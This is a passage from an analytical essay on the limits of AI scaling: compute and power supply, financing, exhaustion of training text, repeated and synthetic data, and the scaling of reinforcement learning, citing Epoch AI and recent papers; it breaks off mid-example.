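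Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they reach about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it after about three and a half years. Their compute could then grow no faster than the world's, and by the table above, a 3.6-month doubling time would become 5.4 months.

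AI companies use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. More efficient serving helps, but a company short of chips still has to choose between answering paying users and running experiments. Whitfill and colleagues count only research compute, so in their model the growth of horizons could slow even if a company's total compute kept growing as fast as before.

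### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The largest runs then took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so six more years at that rate would bring them to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
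|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last constraint exists because a network has to process its layers in order, and adding chips can't shorten the wait between them indefinitely. The estimate for training data was the most uncertain, with a range of more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely feasible and that power would probably limit growth first, followed by chips.

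At first, the largest training runs grew faster than fourfold a year. That rate implied a run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by August 2025, and Grok 4 had already used 5 × 10^26 by July. But Grok 4 is still the largest run Epoch AI knows of, while fourfold growth would have produced one of about 1.3 × 10^27 by now. Companies don't always disclose their training compute, so a larger run may exist. Starting from Grok 4's total, developers would now need about 4.5-fold growth a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

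A lack of hardware doesn't explain the pause. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of computing power. In ten months at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, it could perform about 3 × 10^28 operations, roughly 60 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

Developers have chosen to use their chips for purposes other than scaling up training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times as large as its predecessor, but that GPT-5 broke the pattern, which would have required 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. When Whitfill and colleagues check for a bend in the power law, they assume that OpenAI uses only a tenth of its research compute for training and the rest for experiments.

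The 2024 forecast has therefore looked sound so far as an estimate of what is feasible, but it was a poor guide to the size of the training runs developers would choose. Epoch AI did warn that it was not predicting whether companies would pay for such runs.

### Power, memory and packaging

Epoch AI calculates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need roughly 6 gigawatts of power. The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but more efficient chips should reduce the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by two, and longer training by three. Together these reduce it by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's power.

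Today's largest AI data centers are approaching one gigawatt of power, and a site that size takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion is expected to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would mean slower growth unless a larger site opens first. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, but this requires building very fast connections between them.

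Electricity forecasts imply a much sharper slowdown than chip sales do. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency projects data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The AI share of the increase equals about 43 gigawatts of continuous power.

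Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts current AI power use in the tens of gigawatts. If the starting point is 30 gigawatts, the agency's projection implies growth of about 1.2-fold a year. Chips' computation per watt has historically grown about 1.28-fold a year, so total AI compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold growth in recent chip sales. Either the agency's projection is too low, chip efficiency will improve much faster than before, or compute growth will slow sharply.

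The agency lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as limits. A company can avoid some of the grid delay by building its own power supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could bring large amounts of new gas or solar power online within three to five years of deciding to. It expected power infrastructure for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

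Fewer companies make chips, so chip production may be harder to expand. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed next to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the parts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified memory and packaging, not the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Memory has since risen to 63% of component costs, from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. New factories can relieve such a shortage, but they take years to build, and their owners have to believe that demand will last.

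### Who is paying?

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone were planning to spend as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). In June, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending by those four and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any growth beyond that point requires borrowing, selling shares or spending savings.

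The developers that rent much of this hardware are growing quickly but losing money. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. OpenAI's quarterly revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

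Over the year, revenue grew faster than the compute bill at Anthropic and about as fast at OpenAI, which supports continued growth better than the losses suggest. But Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, just enough to keep up with a compute bill that quadruples.

Lenders have been willing to lend before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. For example, a separate company is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and it will repay the debt with the lease payments.

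Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of that loan. Lenders accept 5.75% interest on the largest protected part but want 8.5% on the unprotected part, which they would recover last in a default. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

That seems right for the next year or two, but the arrangement depends on everyone expecting growth. Suppliers are guaranteeing loans that pay for their own products. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's sales would fall together, and the next loan would be much harder to get.

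### Ten percent of world output

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, or almost 1% of world output. Hyperscalers' spending has been growing about 70% a year. Suppose that all AI spending keeps growing at that rate and that world output grows 5% a year in money terms. AI's share then grows by a factor of 1.7/1.05, or 1.62, each year. The time it takes to go from 1% to 10% is

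ln(10)/ln(1.62) ≈ 4.8 years.

| Year | AI capital spending as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0% |
| 2027 | 1.6% |
| 2028 | 2.6% |
| 2029 | 4.2% |
| 2030 | 6.9% |
| 2031 | 11.1% |

All investment, including housing, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of world output. At the same growth rate, AI spending would take up a large part of that investment by 2031 and exceed all of it two years later.

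Even this path wouldn't sustain fourfold annual growth in compute. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, the amount of new compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, the same as the recent growth in chip sales. Fourfold growth would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, and spending would then reach 10% of world output in two and a half years.

Optimists reply that AI could pay for itself by making the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an investment of several trillion would be worthwhile if AI could do a modest fraction of their work. But investors have to put up the trillions before they know whether the resulting models can do that work, which is what the extrapolation is supposed to establish. They might invest in stages, with each generation of models earning enough to justify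 the next, but then one disappointing generation could slow investment.

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report, argued that compute and investment would likely keep growing to 2030. It named changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. The May 2026 newsletter, by contrast, describes compute growth as unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally soon. Both could be right if spending keeps rising for most of the decade and slows around its end.

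*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, forecasting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would then grow about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, not much faster than better chips would allow with flat spending. The essay concludes that repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

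These limits would probably slow progress, bending the curve on a chart of horizons, but none of them implies that progress would stop on a particular date. As the May newsletter notes, constant spending would still add to the stock of chips for years, and companies can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Cheaper answers and expensive firsts

Spending would matter less if AI kept getting cheaper at its current rate. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

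In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 750 times less. Costs have fallen more slowly elsewhere. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring about 27% fell roughly threefold over eight months of 2025, a rate of about fivefold a year.

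These figures measure the cost of repeating something AI can already do. Suppose a task costs $1,000 when a model first manages it. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the task will cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. But the next task, which no model could do at first, may cost $5,000 when a model first manages it. The cost of existing abilities can keep falling indefinitely while each new ability costs more than the last.

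*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds in benchmark data that the price of a fixed level of performance falls quickly, while the price of running the newest frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year because they are larger and generate more reasoning text. The price per answer also excludes most of the cost of the research behind the model. A small model can be cheap partly because its developer learned from a large one, and someone had to pay for the large model and the failed experiments.

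Falling prices indirectly help finance the development of frontier models. They attract customers, whose use has grown faster than unit costs have fallen, so total spending has risen. They also let researchers run more experiments on the same budget. Neither effect guarantees that the next ability will be affordable to develop, because customers may be content with existing ones.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, assume that if investment stopped growing, chips would still improve about 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so the compute cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford to reproduce today's most expensive results, even if frontier models had stopped improving.

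They caution that more advanced AI may need much more compute, especially where rivals compete, as in cyber-defense. Their calculation also treats algorithmic progress as independent of spending. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that better algorithms depend on a growing supply of compute for experiments, flat budgets would slow the fall in prices as well.

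## Will training data run out?

Developers can buy more chips more easily than they can buy more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year for web text, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year.

### What a fixed supply of text does to loss

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, shows how a shortage of text would make progress level off. If the number of tokens (D) stays fixed while the size of the network (N) grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss (L) approaches E + B/D^β, which no network can get below, however large. The table uses the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues and sets D to 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024.

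| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Penalty for finite size | Penalty for finite data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 1.857 |
| 700 billion | 6.3 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.084 | 1.812 |
| 7 trillion | 6.3 × 10^26 | 0.017 | 0.084 | 1.791 |
| 70 trillion | 6.3 × 10^27 | 0.008 | 0.084 | 1.782 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.084 | 1.774 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.045, and the third lowers it by only 0.009. A twentyfold increase in text, to 300 trillion tokens, would lower the floor on loss by less than 0.05 and leave a data penalty of 0.036.

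Kim and colleagues produced this plateau in an experiment with only 200 million tokens. With carefully tuned training, loss approached 3.43 as the networks grew, and their fitted curve puts a network of 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 of that limit. With standard settings, the 1.4-billion-parameter network had a higher loss than one with 600 million, probably because it overfitted, learning the particular training text too closely. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the Chinchilla formula can't represent overfitting.

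A reduction of 0.05 is about the gap in loss that the formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose MMLU scores differed by more than seven points. For a very large network, it would also more than halve the excess loss. Much reasoning ability could therefore depend on the missing text. However, reasoning could keep improving even if loss plateaus, since OpenAI's reasoning models improved quickly while the company's pretraining loss was flat. The calculation also extrapolates the formula to over 200 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

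### How much text is there?

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They began with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

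They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, so they assumed that only 10% to 40% of it, after duplicates are removed, is good enough for training. They also multiplied the supply by up to five because developers can use the same text several times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives a result of about 300 trillion tokens, including repeats, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Applying only the quality adjustment to the unadjusted median leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct text.

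The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of such text had to come from books, papers and other curated sources, which limited its estimate of the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments found that models trained on carefully filtered web text can outperform those trained on curated collections, and that repeating data a few times does little harm. The revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers who train small models on a lot of text would run out earlier, in 2027 at five times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters and in 2025 at 100 times that ratio.

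Newer sources are more pessimistic, partly because they define good text more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the supply of high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, the same as the abandoned 2022 figure, and says training sets are approaching that size. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) states that developers have already exhausted the high-quality public collections.

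The training sets that developers disclose have stopped growing. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) about 10.6 trillion. Both totals include some generated text, and both are below Llama 3's total from 2024. Villalobos and colleagues had measured growth by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the largest sets would have grown from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to nearly 60 trillion now.

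Neither model comes from a leading American developer, and those companies mostly keep such figures secret. How much text they use depends heavily on how small they make their networks. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would use about 18 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 times that ratio, the top of Patel and Han's range for frontier models, it would use about 180 trillion.

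If developers never had more than 300 trillion tokens of text, they could still make networks larger. Epoch AI calculates that the improvement from doing so would eventually level off at about what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring with unlimited text. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years.

### Using the same text again

Repetition is the cheapest way round the limit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* treated repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text:

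effective tokens = U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* measures how long repeats stay useful. If R\* is 15, close to the fitted value, four passes are equivalent to training on 3.7U tokens of fresh text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5U. The limit is 16U, however many passes are made.

The formula underestimates the harm of repeating text when networks are large. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models and found that too many passes make loss rise, which the formula can't represent. In its simplest form, their correction adds a penalty proportional to R × N/U to the Chinchilla formula, so repeats raise loss more when the network is large and the text is scarce. For 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget,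 a fuller version of their law predicted the lowest loss with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the Chinchilla formula predicted it with 700 million parameters and ten passes. When they trained both models, the larger had a lower perplexity (e raised to the loss), 17.7 compared with 20.4. They also found that strong weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%.

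Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by finding how much fresh text gives the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeats fell to half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, which is 5.5 at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. So developers who train small networks on huge amounts of text use up the supply faster, but they can also repeat it more often.

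Repetition does more harm when it is uneven. Chudnovsky and colleagues drew 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and 10% from a pool of repeated ones. Repeating a moderate-sized pool hurt more than repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny one thousands of times. The harm was worst at roughly 100 to 155 repeats, where a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% of the compute. Web datasets contain such repeats by accident because filters miss near-duplicates.

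The largest network in any of these experiments had about 9 billion parameters. The results suggest that a gain of a few times the original data supply is realistic, but a gain of a hundred times is not.

### Pictures, private messages and hired writers

Images and video add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image or second of video as about 30 tokens, which puts the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. They concluded that this was too little to prevent a bottleneck. The International AI Safety Report adds that a video frame contains less meaning than a paragraph, so developers need new techniques for models to learn much from video.

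Private text is more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. But demand for data grows so quickly that adding all of this text to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would also violate users' privacy on a huge scale, and the text is divided among rival companies.

Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That expense seemed absurd in 2024, but it seems slightly less so now that four technology companies may invest $740 billion this year. However, people typing at that pace all day would write little that is useful for training, and developers would do better to spend the money on a smaller number of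 experts.

### Text that models write

The main worry about generated text is model collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of earlier models. Over many generations, rare content disappears first. For example, if a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, even a perfect model that generates 1,000 documents would leave it out 37% of the time. When that happens, a successor trained only on those documents could never recover the fact.

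In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, an increase of 0.34 in loss. When they kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

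In practice, developers don't throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using each generation's output, either to replace the existing data or to add to it. Loss rose under replacement, but under accumulation it stayed level or fell. A simple linear model explains the difference. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. Under accumulation, the i-th generation adds error in proportion to 1/i², so the total stays bounded, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The experiment used very small networks, and its original dataset consisted of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

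Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and argue that the most alarming results depend on deleting earlier data, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously. This matters for reasoning because difficult inferences are rare in text and hardly affect average loss, so a model could lose some of them without its developer noticing. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping earlier data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases where the usual assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

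Generated text can also help, if developers mix it with human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary web text alone, given a large enough budget. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster, and models trained on generated textbooks alone did worse in many subjects.

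Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much human text synthetic rewrites can replace. They started with 200 million tokens of human text and used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document up to 32 times. Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then levelled off. Training on 1.48 times as much human text would have achieved the same reduction. Inserting generated explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised this factor to 1.80.

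The rewriting model had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge probably passed to the small one. The team gives reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. Still, a company training the world's best model has no better model to rewrite its data, and may gain less. The same caution applies to *It's All Training* (2026), which presents small models that trained only on generated text and match or trail others that trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens.

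### Learning more from each token

Developers who have more compute than text can use the extra compute to learn more from the same text. In 2025, Kim and colleagues used weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, which stopped large networks from overfitting. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. With unlimited compute, the two techniques together would reach the same loss as the standard method with 5.17 times less text. Running many networks at once takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single network, an eighth the size of the group, to imitate it. This network kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

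If that factor held for 15 trillion tokens, they would be as useful as about 78 trillion, and the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula would fall by 37%. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the advantage will last as the amount of text grows, but their main experiments used only 1/75,000 as much text as Llama 3. One also can't simply multiply this gain by the gain from repetition, because their method already makes many passes over the text.

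### Is difficult reasoning scarcer than text?

Training data will almost certainly run out. Lovelace and colleagues note that collections in specialized subjects such as mathematics and code are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could use. One filtered collection of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, holds 73 billion tokens, about half a percent of Llama 3's training text. Larger collections exist, but most mathematical writing isn't difficult.

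Published reasoning is also incomplete, because a paper gives the finished proof but leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying each step. Kim and colleagues later found that inserting explanations helped models learn, which suggests that ordinary documents omit useful steps. Methods for stretching a limited supply of data work best where data is scarcest. On MegaMath-Web-Pro, the 2025 team's methods did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with all 73 billion.

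In subjects with checkable answers, models can make their own training data by proposing solutions and keeping the correct ones. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn much better from checked examples than from unchecked ones, and sometimes better than from the full set of human-written examples. This supply of data has no obvious limit, just as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself, could keep generating new games.

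Varied training data is harder to generate than large amounts of it. A program can write a trillion long additions, but they all teach the same procedure, and the many games AlphaZero played against itself taught it only about those games. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) gets more variety by building mathematical training material from ordinary pretraining documents, so it still draws on what people have written. Problems also have to get harder as models improve, because a model learns little from problems it always solves.

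Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This is most plausible where a program or an experiment can check the outcome. The International AI Safety Report describes attempts to train separate models as checkers for other subjects, but a checker that misjudges a legal argument will pass the mistake on to the model being trained. A shortage of human text would therefore probably limit progress to fewer subjects before stopping it altogether, which counts against a forecast of *broad* reasoning.

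### The warnings and the loss curves

*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported in April 2024 on headlines that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The leader of the study by Villalobos and colleagues told Quach that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has since fallen by about a fifth. This drop counts against the headlines more than against Villalobos and colleagues, who expected developers to find ways around the limit.

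It isn't clear which ways they found. Better selection of text probably helped, as it did in Patel and Han's small experiments, and it doesn't require a larger web. But OpenAI measures loss only on code, where programs can check generated examples, so its measurements might not reveal a shortage of other text. Loss on newly written prose from many subjects would be a better test. If that loss levelled off while loss on code kept falling, developers would have run short of text in general and be progressing mainly where they can generate their own.

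## Do new methods keep progress going when an old one flattens?

A shortage of text would slow pretraining, but developers could still improve their models in other ways. People who expect exponential growth to continue often argue that this growth can consist of several logistic curves. In their view, progress from each method speeds up and then levels off, and a newer method takes over before the slowdown shows in the overall trend.

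Suppose each method eventually adds 28 points to a capability index like Epoch AI's, along a logistic curve with k = 2 per year. In the middle column below, new methods reach their inflection points in years 1, 3, 5 and so on. In the last column, the third and later methods all come two years late.

| Year | Index, methods on time | Index, third method late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 |
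| 3 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 56 | 53 |
| 6 | 84 | 59 |
| 8 | 112 | 84 |

When the methods arrive on time, the index rises by about 14 points a year. If time horizons grow exponentially with the index, they also grow exponentially over time at a steady rate, although progress from any single method does not. When the third method is late, progress almost stops between years 4 and 6. The two columns differ by only half a point in year 3, so a forecaster looking at the scores would have had almost no warning of the slowdown.

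Extending the straight line means assuming that developers will find another method about as powerful as the last one, and that it will work before the last one's gains flatten. Continued progress in Ge, Bastani and Bastani's two-part model depends on the same assumption, since the model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

Developers improve their chances of continued progress by moving money and researchers to whatever works best. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. But companies can only switch to methods that have already been discovered. If methods this powerful turned up at random, once every two years on average, there would be a 14% chance of waiting more than four years for the next one.

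### The switch to reasoning models

The clearest example of one method taking over from another is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that developers had almost stopped scaling up pretraining by then. GPT-4.5 used ten times more compute, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Developers instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. Epoch AI attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o in science and mathematics to this training rather than to a large increase in training compute.

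Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's time horizons also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The estimated April speedup came five months before the first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning training contributed.

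OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling again, and faster, in 2026, so pretraining had not reached its ceiling. Progress had flattened largely because the company was putting its effort elsewhere. One well-timed new method and one old method that recovered are too little evidence to establish how regularly new methods arrive when they are needed.

### Does reinforcement learning have a ceiling?

When reinforcement learning scores each attempt only as right or wrong, an attempt provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. It provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt provides 0.08 bits on average, and at 0% it provides none. Pretraining gets a correction from every token, so reinforcement learning needs far more computation to get the same amount of information.

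Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with this kind of compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If C grows exponentially, the formula becomes a logistic curve in time. With B = 1, going from 10% of the gain to 90% takes 81 times as much compute, or about two years for a developer who increases compute tenfold a year.

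The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems it hadn't trained on, with 16 attempts at each. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a developer can use such curves by doing a little reinforcement learning on a few base models, predicting where each run would end up, and then deciding on the big run.

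The ceiling applies to a particular model and training recipe, not to reinforcement learning in general. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has been updated since, reports that in the same experiments a larger model matched and then passed one with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first. These changes produce a small series of logistic curves, in which each improved recipe levels off higher than the last.

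Newer work suggests the ceiling is harder to locate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results as well as a curve that levels off. The table shows why, using a hypothetical model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1.

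| Compute relative to C_mid | S-shaped curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 56% | 63% |
| 100 | 60% | 86% |

In the paper's experiments, both formulas predicted mathematics scores well, and coding and planning scores less well, for runs with up to twice the compute used in the fit. Developers who plan a tenfold increase need predictions well beyond that range. Khatri and colleagues also tested on problems similar to the training problems, so a high ceiling in their experiments wouldn't show that a model reasons better about other subjects.

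### What longer answers cost

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of raising a reasoning model's scores, training it with more reinforcement learning and using more inference compute to let it reason longer. It uses OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 on AIME, a US mathematics competition for high school students. Going from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, but only about 100 times as much inference compute. In that range, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 15 points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30.

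Increases of this size were affordable only because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the budget. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because of this problem.

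Ord also estimated how much of the improvement from reasoning training came from longer answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, another set of competition questions, reinforcement learning added 6 points when answers stayed the same length. Letting the model write up to 30 times as much added another 28, or 82% of the total. The training also contributed to those 28 points, since it taught the model to use a long chain of reasoning productively. But a developer pays for training once and pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model. Ord expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to require answers that are orders of magnitude longer still.

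Ord's numbers come from a few early reasoning models and don't include later improvements in training methods. Some hope that developers have so far trained on poor-quality tasks and that better ones will produce a sudden jump. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would lift progress far above the existing trend. Capability scores have kept rising through 2026, but companies improved pretraining and reinforcement learning at the same time, so the scores don't show whether Ord was right about either kind of compute.

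### New ability, or ability that was already there?

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining, then the two logistic curves are not independent, because a plateau in pretraining would eventually limit what reinforcement learning could add.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence for this view. They tested models on mathematics, code and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model k attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

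An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 problems, the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 and no chance of solving the other 10. After training, it has an 80% chance per attempt on each of 60 and no chance on the other 40.

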